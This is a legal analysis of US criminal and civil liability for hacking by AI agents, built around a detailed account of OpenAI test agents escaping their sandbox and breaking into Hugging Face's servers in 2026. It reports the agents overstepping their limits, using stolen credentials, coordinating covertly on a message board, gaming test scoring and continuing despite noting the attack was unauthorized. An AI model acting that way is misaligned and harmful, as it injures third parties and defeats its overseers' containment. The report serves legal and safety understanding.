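# Legal liability of AI companies for hacking done by or with their models

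## How the law assigns responsibility for a computer break-in

Liability for hacking means having to answer in court, to a prosecutor or a victim, for entering a computer without permission. American hacking law dates from the 1980s, when legislators had human intruders in mind. By 2026 the intruder could also be an AI agent, an AI model that takes actions on computers over many steps with little or no human direction. In July of that year OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to get into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google then made their own disclosures, which ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) recounts.

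The law is unsettled on whether developers, the companies that build and train such models, must pay for the harm or can be prosecuted. For *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) asked members of Congress, former federal officials and cybersecurity lawyers, and their answers varied widely. Some of the confusion comes from treating all AI break-ins alike.

### Three situations

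The case that alarmed Congress is the test break-in, in which a developer or its contractor sets a model a hacking exercise to find out what it can do, and the model gets out of the exercise and into a real organisation's computers. Usually nobody wanted the break-in to happen, but the developer chose the task, built the test environment and ran the machines, so there is no customer or criminal to share the blame.

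A different dispute arises when a user gives an agent a job, and often a password, and the agent enters a system the user may have no right to send it into. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity on roughly these facts. It alleges that Perplexity's browser, Comet, kept entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, with the customers' consent, after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. The parties disagree about whether the customers' permission is enough without Amazon's.

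Misuse, the most familiar of the three, occurs when an outsider uses a developer's model to break into a computer. The outsider's guilt is straightforward. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, compares the model's help to that of a human accomplice, which does not excuse the person who planned the crime. Whether the company that supplied the model shares responsibility remains an open question.

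Lawyers can also sort the cases by what the user asked for, as in *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a client advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird. The cases range from a user ordering the agent to hack to the agent doing something that neither its developer nor its operator foresaw. In a harder case between these, an employee tells a very capable agent to find out what a competitor plans to charge next year. The employee has not asked for a break-in, but may have had good reason to expect one. Criminal charges against the user then depend on how predictable the break-in was and how much the user knew about how the agent tends to behave.

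### Criminal and civil cases

Only a government can bring a criminal prosecution for hacking. The prosecutor must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction can lead to a fine, the forfeiture of property or, only for individuals such as a company's engineers and executives, prison.

The person or company harmed by a break-in can bring a civil case without a prosecutor, and so can some public agencies. The plaintiff has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. If it wins, the court can order the defendant to pay compensation, called damages, or issue an injunction, which orders the defendant to do something or stop doing it. The same break-in can lead to both a criminal and a civil case, and a developer that is not prosecuted may still have to pay damages.

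Criminal and civil liability for hacking overlap because the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is a criminal statute that also lets some victims sue. Courts must interpret its words the same way in both kinds of case, and most of the published opinions on it come from civil suits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023). So a judge who interprets "access" or "authorization" in a way that lets a company recover damages for what an AI agent did may also expand what counts as a crime.

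### Mental states

A crime generally requires a wrongful act together with a blameworthy state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. Most of the difficulty with AI break-ins lies in the second half. Suppose that a company is testing an agent with a talent for finding security holes, and that the agent ends up inside a hospital's records system. The company's people might have had any of these states of mind, from the most blameworthy to the least:

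1. Intent: a manager told the agent to get into the hospital and copy the records.
2. Knowledge: an engineer gave no such order, but saw from the logs that the agent was using a stolen hospital password, and let it run because the test had an hour left.
3. Recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk: the agent had escaped from two earlier tests through the same gap, the security team had warned about it, and the director approved a third run without closing it.
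4. Negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care: nobody realised that the test machine had a live internet connection, although an ordinary check would have shown it.

Knowledge here means that the engineer knew the facts, even if the engineer did not know that the law forbade what was happening. Under Justice Department policy, which Johnson quotes, prosecutors in CFAA cases should be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Courts treat deliberate avoidance of the truth, or wilful blindness, as a substitute for knowledge, so closing the log window to avoid finding out does not protect the engineer. Alston & Bird expect the doctrine to matter for companies that release powerful agents and deliberately avoid asking how the agents get their results.

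It is harder to say when recklessness would support a prosecution. The Just Security guide draws on older cases about dangerous products and animals. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives had known of the flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a show. A prosecution did succeed against Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose two dogs killed a neighbour after she had ignored repeated warnings and about thirty earlier incidents. The guide infers that criminal liability would become a realistic prospect only if a developer had received specific, credible warnings of serious harm and refused feasible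 safeguards.

These comparisons probably make prosecution look easier than it is. All three cases involved a death, and homicide law has long covered reckless killings. Most hacking offences require the access itself to be intentional or knowing, so they may not cover a company that recklessly released an agent, however badly it behaved.

Negligence is rarely a crime, but it is the usual basis of a civil claim for damages. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, gave ABC News the example of a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked, not wanting anyone to be mauled but knowing that it could happen. The common law is stricter than this example implies. The keeper of a wild animal is generally liable for injuries it causes even if the lock was sound, under a rule called strict liability, which doesn't require fault. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University,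 has asked Congress to apply that rule to AI developers and deployers when a cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death, as reported by LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Under his proposal, victims would still have to prove fault in the typical break-in so far, where the harm is stolen data and repair costs.

When a customer uses a model to hack, the law requires an even higher mental state to hold the developer criminally liable. To convict the developer of aiding the crime, a prosecutor would generally have to show that it took some step to help and wanted the crime to succeed, not just that it knew some of its customers were criminals.

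### What the hacking laws cover, and whom

Congress passed the first version of the CFAA in 1984. The Congressional Research Service counts seven kinds of conduct that the statute now covers. The central one is getting into a computer without permission, or exceeding the permission one has, and obtaining information. Others include damaging computers, fraud, trafficking in passwords and extortion. The law depends heavily on what the intruder knew. Maximum penalties range from a year in prison for a simple first offence of obtaining information to life for deliberately damaging a computer and knowingly or recklessly causing a death.

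The states have their own computer crime statutes, which prohibit much of the same conduct as federal law, in different wording. California's statute, Penal Code section 502 (the CDAFA), also allows some victims to sue.

None of these laws provides a way to put the model itself on trial. The CFAA's definition of "person", as published on the federal government's site govinfo, lists individuals, firms, corporations and government bodies and ends with "legal or other entity". A lawyer might try to stretch "other entity" to cover an AI model, but winning that argument would achieve little. A model owns nothing, so it cannot pay damages or a fine, and it cannot be imprisoned. American law does not recognize it as a person who can sue or be sued, and Just Security discusses an AI's own guilt only in closing remarks about superintelligence.

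Courts have convicted corporations, which aren't human either, for more than a century. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court held that a company answers for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Ohm drew on this parallel when he told senators that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of OpenAI's summer would produce something resembling an indictment, complete with a confession. The legal difficulty is intent. When an employee intends a break-in, the law attributes that intent to the company, but no court has established that an AI agent can intend anything in the legal sense, so there may be no intent to attribute. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, and calling software an agent does not make it one. According to Just Security,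 courts could extend the 1909 rule to AI systems by asking whether the system was doing the job the company gave it.

Civil law addressed responsibility for AI sooner. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal heard a claim against Air Canada, whose website chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. California has since enacted AB 316, which bars civil defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because an AI acted autonomously.

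### Who can bring a case

The victim has the most direct claim, under a hacking statute or for negligence. But it may have reasons not to sue, especially if it does business with the developer.

US attorneys, the Justice Department's chief prosecutors in each district, bring federal prosecutions based on investigations by the FBI or the Secret Service. The president appoints US attorneys and can dismiss them, so the president's view on whether AI companies need restraining can affect these prosecutions.

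The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, cannot prosecute crimes, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm pointed senators to this power and to state injury law. The FTC might call it unfair to run dangerous tests behind weak barriers, or deceptive to advertise barriers that did not hold. But a company's first violation usually leads to an order to change its conduct, with fines only if it disobeys.

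State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer-protection laws and can ask a court to stop conduct that endangers the public. Voters elect most of them, so they don't depend on the White House for their jobs. A private group, such as a consumer organisation or an AI safety charity, has the least scope to sue, because it must normally show that it lost something itself, even when the public has good reason to be alarmed.

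### One intrusion, several laws

More than one of these parties can act on the same event. Suppose a California company runs an agent on rented servers in Virginia, and the agent breaks into a New York firm that holds records on people in Texas. The CFAA covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which includes practically every computer connected to the internet, even machines abroad if they affect American commerce. Each of the four states may also have a claim, depending on where the offence or injury occurred under its statute.

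Under the US Constitution, the federal government and each state are separate sovereigns, so an acquittal in one system does not by itself prevent a prosecution in the other. Civil plaintiffs can bring federal and state claims in a single complaint, but they cannot collect twice for the same loss. Amazon, for example, sued Perplexity under both the federal CFAA and California's CDAFA over the same visits to its website.

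Congress can displace, or preempt, state law, but it did not do so when it wrote the CFAA. Parts of the statute rely on state law. An earlier state conviction for unauthorised access can raise the federal sentence, and the one-year maximum for obtaining information becomes five years if the intruder was furthering a crime or civil wrong under any state's law.

### No federal statute on harm done by AI

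All of this is general law that lawyers are adapting to break-ins by AI. As of December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on liability for harm done by AI. Proposals have been before Congress since at least 2025, when Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee announced in *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The act would let people sue AI companies as they can sue the makers of other products.

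The break-ins of 2026 led to bills aimed more directly at hacking. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy drafted an AI Agent Accountability Act with civil and criminal penalties for hacking by agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that it had already been introduced, but LaCasse, writing a day later, reported that the senators still planned to introduce it. Hawley said the bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan circulated a draft called the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Those third parties would include hacking victims who had never been the developer's customers.

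None of these had become law when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. The party was then still preparing liability bills for the session that begins in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). In December, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) still described a federal standard only as something the elections might bring. Any such bill will also have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation, as *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (Londono, 2026) pointed out.

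## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: was it a federal crime?

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented test break-in so far. As Alston & Bird point out, a person who knowingly did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a crime under the CFAA. But the agents did it during a test, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted it to happen or knew about it at the time.

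Based on what is publicly known so far, OpenAI probably did not commit a federal hacking crime. The CFAA offences that best fit the facts all require intent to enter someone else's computer or to damage one, and even extreme carelessness is not enough. The case is closer than it looked in July, though, because OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been escaping their test environments since May.

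### The test and the earlier escapes

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a public set of exercises from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Each exercise gives an agent a piece of software with a specified flaw. The agent has to break in through that flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag, as proof. Some of the exercises are probably impossible, since 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

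Most of the agents ran on an unnamed research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to see the most the models could do. It kept the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without a direct internet connection. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it through Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores software packages and downloads new ones from outside.

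Artifactory had been a weak point for two months. On May 8 an agent in a training run needed files from the web, and tried and failed to get online by attacking Artifactory. By May 26 other agents had succeeded. At about that time an OpenAI team noticed some forbidden internet access and saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. Also on May 26, agents doing unrelated research work found six Hugging Face access tokens, which work like passwords, exposed on the internet. The agents used the tokens to create a repository on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

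On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator privileges on Artifactory, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. OpenAI's responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. It continued until the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory on July 4. This time the responders found an unauthorised user account and programs the agents had installed. OpenAI took the system offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and reported the flaw to JFrog. It restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

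### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

Despite the repairs, an agent reached a public website just after midnight UTC on July 8, and by that night the agents had a new message board. On July 9 they took over a machine that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting, which gave them a base outside OpenAI. They guessed that Hugging Face might store material about the exercises, and on July 10 one of them found working tokens for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset.

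The break-in began early on Saturday, July 11. An agent uploaded a dataset designed to expose files from Hugging Face's servers when they processed it, and obtained files that included passwords for internal systems. That afternoon an agent got one of the servers to run its commands. By July 13, when Hugging Face shut them out, the agents had run code on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level control of part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test.

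METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents were mostly looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system, whereas Hugging Face and OpenAI had both concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers. This makes little legal difference, since either way the agents were breaking in to obtain information.

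On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent system had broken into its systems and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On July 19, OpenAI shut the test down after an alarm about agents attacking its own systems. On July 20, its investigators found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that day. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and that it had deliberately run them with weaker safeguards.

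Published accounts of how long the attack lasted range from under two days to four and a half because they count different things. Hugging Face's own timeline runs from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, about four and a half days. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), a post on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes the timeline at length. The four and a half days include two in which the agents were still preparing. The agents spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, which gives both figures.

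*AI Gone Rogue*, by three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), gives the shortest duration, with roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. That duration fits only the 46 hours or so after the agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server. But the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed cover the whole campaign, and nearly 5,000 of them date from July 9 and 10, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

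For a criminal case, this evidence is stronger on what the agents did than on what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. There is independent confirmation of the agents' actions, although METR warned that it had relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the records. The only account of what staff knew is OpenAI's own, and METR agreed not to examine the safeguards or the company's handling of the incident.

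### The four offences

Four CFAA offences come closest to the facts:

| Offence | What the defendant must do | State of mind about the damage | Longest prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 1030(a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization, or exceed authorized access, and obtain information | No damage needed | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmit a program, code or command that damages a computer | Intent | 10 years |
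| § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization and damage it | Recklessness | 5 years |
| § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization, causing both damage and loss | None | 1 year |

The ten-year and five-year maximums for the damage offences apply only if the crime had serious consequences, such as losses of $5,000 or more within a year.

**Obtaining information, (a)(2).** Most of this offence is easy to prove. Hugging Face's servers are protected computers, and the agents used stolen passwords to get further into them and took private code. The prosecutor would not have to show damage or a profit motive. In *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, published by Above the Law the week of the disclosure, the legal journalist Joe Patrice found nearly all the elements in OpenAI's own announcement.

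The remaining questions are whether the "intentionally" requirement was met and whose intention counts. Patrice argued that the agents were plainly trying to get into Hugging Face and that the statute requires no more. He cited work by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that courts should judge intent by how a system functions, without asking whether it has a mind.

METR's findings strengthen this argument considerably. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and many others noted that the attack was outside their task. A few held back, but most carried on. METR found only a handful that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. If an employee had left notes like these, a prosecutor would need little else to prove intent. But no court has held that an AI agent can form criminal intent, so a prosecutor would need to show that a human had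 it. The people at OpenAI did intend the agents to hack, but only the company's own test machines, which the agents had permission to attack.

**Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A).** This is the only damage offence that does not require intentional access. The defendant must have knowingly caused the transmission of code or commands, and OpenAI's staff knew their agents would send attack code. But the defendant must also have intended to damage a computer without authorization, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted to damage Hugging Face's. A prosecutor might argue that the intent to break the test software carries over to the servers the agents broke into, just as a man who shoots at one person and kills another is still guilty of murder. The comparison doesn't work well because the gunman, unlike OpenAI's staff, meant to commit a crime from the start.

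**Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B).** Cohen and colleagues put most weight on this offence. They think that disabling a very capable model's safeguards and then running it in an environment connected to outside networks supports a plausible theory of recklessness.

Recklessness is the standard only for the damage. The defendant must first have accessed the computer intentionally, like someone who climbs through a neighbour's window on purpose and then carelessly starts a fire. If everything OpenAI has published is true, its position is closer to that of someone whose bulldozer rolls into the house because he parked it uphill without setting the brake. However reckless that was, he never meant to enter the house. Cohen and colleagues quote the requirement of intentional access, but their theory of recklessness doesn't explain how a prosecutor would meet it.

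**Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C).** The prosecutor does not have to prove any state of mind about the damage, so even a careful intruder who breaks something by accident is guilty. But the access must again be intentional, so the offence fails against OpenAI for the same reason.

### Whether copying counts as damage

All three (a)(5) offences also require damage, which the CFAA defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged and probably would not count as damage today. In 2000 a federal court in Seattle held, in *Shurgard Storage Centers v. Safeguard Self Storage*, that taking a company's confidential information could impair the information's integrity, but many later courts have disagreed. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court observed that the statute's definitions of damage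 and loss focus on technological harm, such as corrupted files.

Besides copying data, the agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that repeatedly fetched new instructions. They also set up new processes with high privileges in two connected clusters of machines, joined an outside computer to the company's private network, and altered a private code repository, although nobody merged that change into the live product. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines.

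OpenAI could reply that the service kept running and that Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. METR also describes an agent that could have deleted or rebooted Hugging Face's machines but, as far as METR could tell, did not. A prosecutor would answer that a server that runs an outsider's commands has lost its integrity, even if nobody notices a fault. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger, so a prosecution would be more likely to fail on intent than on damage.

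### The Morris worm

In August Schneier asked why the government was not charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, which he called "also an experiment that escaped the lab." Commentators often cite the worm because it led to the first major appellate ruling on the CFAA, and because it too did more harm than its author had planned.

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, wrote a self-copying program, or worm, to show how poor computer network security was. On November 2, 1988, he released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to disguise its origin. He meant it to spread unnoticed, so it checked each machine for an existing copy and generally left if it found one. Morris worried that administrators would block it by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he programmed it to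 copy itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and copies piled up until computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

A grand jury indicted Morris in July 1989, and a trial jury convicted him in January 1990. That May the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction on March 7, 1991, two years and four months after the worm's release.

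On appeal Morris argued that he had never meant to cause harm. The version of the CFAA then in force punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. The court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, not to the harm. It relied on the statute's history. An earlier version had repeated the mental-state requirement before the words about harm, and Congress removed the repetition in 1986. Congress has since divided the damage offence into the three versions in the table, each with its own rule about damage, and (a)(5)(C) is closest to the law as the court read it in Morris's case.

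The ruling would help a prosecutor in one respect. Morris had accounts at several universities, and he argued that he had at most exceeded his permission to use the network. The court answered that he had exploited flaws in the network's mail and directory programs to get into other machines, which had nothing to do with the programs' intended function. OpenAI would likewise be unlikely to succeed by arguing that Hugging Face invites the public to upload datasets, because that invitation does not cover a dataset designed to extract passwords from the servers.

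On intent, Morris's case helps OpenAI more than Schneier's comparison implies. Morris released his worm deliberately and wanted it to enter other people's computers, though he didn't expect it to do so much damage. OpenAI tried to keep its agents contained, so it didn't expect them to enter anyone else's computers at all. The court also quoted a Senate report explaining why Congress changed the mental state required for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986. The committee wanted to punish deliberate intrusions, not "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless ones".

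The other precedent that Cohen and colleagues rely on, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same limit. A car owner claimed that a remote software update from Porsche had damaged the car's electronics. A federal court in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA even though Porsche had not meant to damage anything. This was a civil case at an early stage, so the owner did not yet have to prove the allegations. More importantly, Porsche had sent the update to the car on purpose.

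### How a company comes to have a state of mind

Courts usually attribute a guilty state of mind to a company when an employee had it while doing their job and acting at least partly for the company's benefit, as *New York Central* requires. The company can be guilty even if it had forbidden the conduct. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction after a purchasing agent in Portland violated company policy and his manager's instructions by threatening a supplier with the loss of the hotel's business.

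If a court treated the agents like employees, OpenAI might be liable even though it told them to stick to the specified flaw. But the employee must also have acted for the company's benefit, which would be hard to prove here. The agents were trying to cheat on OpenAI's own test, which would have made the results worthless to the company. In *Standard Oil Company of Texas v. United States* (1962), an appeals court threw out a company's conviction because the employees had been acting for someone else's benefit. A prosecutor could reply that the agents were at least trying to complete the work OpenAI had given them.

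Prosecutors can sometimes prove what a company knew by combining what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the reports the law required. The appeals court approved an instruction that the jury could add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. Otherwise a company could avoid conviction by keeping each employee ignorant of what the others were doing.

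Pooling would matter at OpenAI because different people saw different warnings. One team noticed the forbidden internet access in May. The responders learned in June how the agents were using Artifactory, and in July they found that the agents had taken Artifactory over. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not realise at the time that the message board existed or how significant it was. A court that pooled what these people knew could treat the company as knowing that its agents had repeatedly broken out.

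But the CFAA requires intentional access, and pooling employees' knowledge does not establish intent if no single employee intended to enter Hugging Face. Courts have also become warier of pooling. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government prove a contractor's guilty knowledge under the False Claims Act, a civil fraud law, by combining facts that its employees had known innocently and separately.

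Wilful blindness is the remaining possibility. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The manufacturer in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. Merely knowing of a substantial risk is recklessness, which is not enough.

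OpenAI's conduct, as it has described it, looks more like recklessness than willful blindness. When the alarm went off on June 27, its responders investigated and correctly worked out what was happening. Letting the run continue may have been a bad decision, but they were not avoiding the facts. It would look more like willful blindness if there were evidence that a manager had told the team to stop looking into the message board, or to keep findings out of writing until the tests were over.

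### The best case for prosecution

A prosecutor would build the case around the restart on July 7. By then OpenAI knew that its agents had misused Artifactory for weeks, taken administrator control of it, and crashed it. The company nevertheless started new tests with Artifactory still in place. METR estimates that there were tens of thousands of agents or more, some with budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI had trained its research model for persistence and switched off the filters that might have stopped the attack. Many of the exercises had no legitimate solution, so a persistent agent could do little except cheat. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

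On these facts the prosecutor could make a strong argument for recklessness. To prove intention, the prosecutor would rely on the old principle that a person intends a result he knows is practically certain to follow from his actions. Someone who plants a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on the cargo intends to kill the passengers, even if he doesn't want them to die. If the people who approved the restart were practically certain that the agents would get out again and break into somebody's computers, a court could find that they intended the break-in.

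The evidence doesn't yet go that far. Most of what OpenAI's staff are known to have seen was agents reaching the internet and attacking OpenAI's own systems, and expecting them to attack another company is a further step. The prosecutor's strongest fact might be the use of other people's Hugging Face tokens on May 26, since that was already an unauthorised use of somebody else's accounts. It would be important to find out whether anyone at OpenAI noticed it before July 7.

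### The best defence

OpenAI would argue that everything it did shows that it meant to keep the agents in and had no intention of breaking into another company. It gave them no direct internet access and told them to use only the flaw specified in each exercise. When it found that they had taken over Artifactory, it shut the system down, fixed the known weaknesses and waited for the rebuilt version before resuming. The agents then got out through a different flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. When OpenAI's staff realised what had happened, they stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face, and they went public a day later.

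The missing safeguards are also less damning than they sound. A developer has to test a model without its filters to learn how dangerous it could be, and Patrice compared this to removing the brakes for a crash test. He concluded that the test did not look like criminal recklessness, though he found it odd to plead surprise at the result of an experiment designed to find out what the models could do. Above the Law published his article before OpenAI described the earlier escapes. His conclusion about recklessness now looks too generous, because a developer whose models had already escaped twice would be expected to strengthen containment before the next test.

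Cohen and colleagues advise that before reducing a model's safeguards, companies record their reasons, the containment measures and who approved the decision. They think a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. It might work for OpenAI, but a memo listing the ways the agents could escape would also prove that the company had known of them.

The rule of lenity also favours the defence. It requires courts to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute for the defendant, and applying "intentionally accesses" to an escaped test would stretch the phrase considerably. The Justice Department's policy on proving what the defendant knew would also be hard to satisfy. A June 2026 executive order told the department to prioritise hacking with AI, but an executive order cannot change the elements of a crime.

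Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so they have until July 2031 to bring them for the attack itself. They can subpoena internal messages that outsiders have not seen, especially those sent between July 5, when OpenAI discovered the agents had taken over Artifactory, and July 7, when it turned the tests back on.

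## What Hugging Face could recover if it sued

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for its losses from the July break-in without waiting for a prosecutor to act. It would probably sue in California, where OpenAI is based, and could rely on the CFAA, California's CDAFA, or the common law of negligence and trespass.

None of these claims fits well. The two hacking statutes would cover the cost of investigating and cleaning up, but they require a state of mind that OpenAI's staff probably didn't have. Negligence describes what seems to have gone wrong at OpenAI much better, but a rule about purely financial harm could stop Hugging Face from recovering most of its costs.

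### The federal claim

Under § 1030(g) of the CFAA, anyone who suffers "damage or loss" from a violation can sue the violator for compensation or an injunction. The treatise chapter *Civil Liability Under the CFAA* quotes the provision, most of which limits that right.

Hugging Face would first have to show one of five kinds of harm. The one that fits is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The other four are remote from this case: interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain federal government computers. Prosecutors can also use a sixth harm on the statute's list, damage to ten or more computers, but private plaintiffs can't, because § 1030(g) refers only to the first five. The Congressional Research Service lists the sixth as grounds for a civil suit, which would help Hugging Face because it had intruders on 41 servers,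 but this appears to be a mistake.

A company's losses can reach $5,000 quickly. The CFAA defines loss as any reasonable cost to the victim, including the cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the system to its earlier condition. Lost revenue counts only if it results from an interruption of service. The time salaried employees spend on the response also counts. In *United States v. Middleton* (2000), a man who had broken into his former employer's computers argued that this time should not count because the company would have paid its staff anyway. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, disagreed because the size of a loss should not depend on whether the victim uses its own employees or hires a contractor.

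Hugging Face did much of the investigation itself. Commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attack code because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). So the company ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the developer Z.ai, on its own machines to review the agents' actions. The cost of the computing and staff time would be part of its loss, if the amounts were reasonable. The $5,000 threshold is a bigger obstacle for the 14 users whose access tokens the agents found, because someone who spent ten minutes replacing a token has lost far less than that.

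A plaintiff that qualifies only through the $5,000 threshold can recover only "economic damages". In *Creative Computing v. Getloaded.com* (2004), the Ninth Circuit held that this term excludes harms such as personal injury and mental distress but includes lost business and goodwill. A court would probably not be so generous now. Lower courts are divided over the Supreme Court's remark in *Van Buren* that loss means technological harm, and most have kept their earlier approaches. The Ninth Circuit had already become stricter before *Van Buren*. In *Andrews v. Sirius XM Radio* (2019), it refused to count the money a man might have made by selling his own personal data. Hugging Face would therefore struggle to recover for customers who left because they no longer trusted it.

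A victim must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, 2026, so it has until about July 2028. The two years can start before a victim knows whom to sue, as a federal appeals court in New York recognised in *Sewell v. Bernardin* (2015). Hugging Face learned within days that the agents were OpenAI's, but only because OpenAI told it. If a developer were less forthcoming, a victim could use up much of the two years trying to identify the intruder.

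### The bar on suits over negligent design

The last sentence of § 1030(g) rules out suits over "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". Congress added it in 2001, two years after Toshiba agreed to a settlement worth about $2.1 billion with laptop owners who had sued under the CFAA over faulty floppy-disk controllers.

OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's complaint is also about badly designed software, since the agents and the sandbox are both software. No court seems to have ruled on whether the bar protects a developer that was running the software itself. The bar's wording favours Hugging Face, because it covers design and manufacture but not operation. Its purpose probably favours Hugging Face too, because Toshiba sold a product that its buyers used, whereas Hugging Face never bought or used OpenAI's agents. If a carmaker's employee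 hits a pedestrian during a road test, the company is responsible for the driving as well as for the car.

Hugging Face would therefore do best to focus its complaint on what OpenAI did while operating the agents, such as letting the June run continue after the alarm and restarting the tests on July 7. Arguing that OpenAI should not have trained its research model to be so persistent would be riskier, because training is much closer to design.

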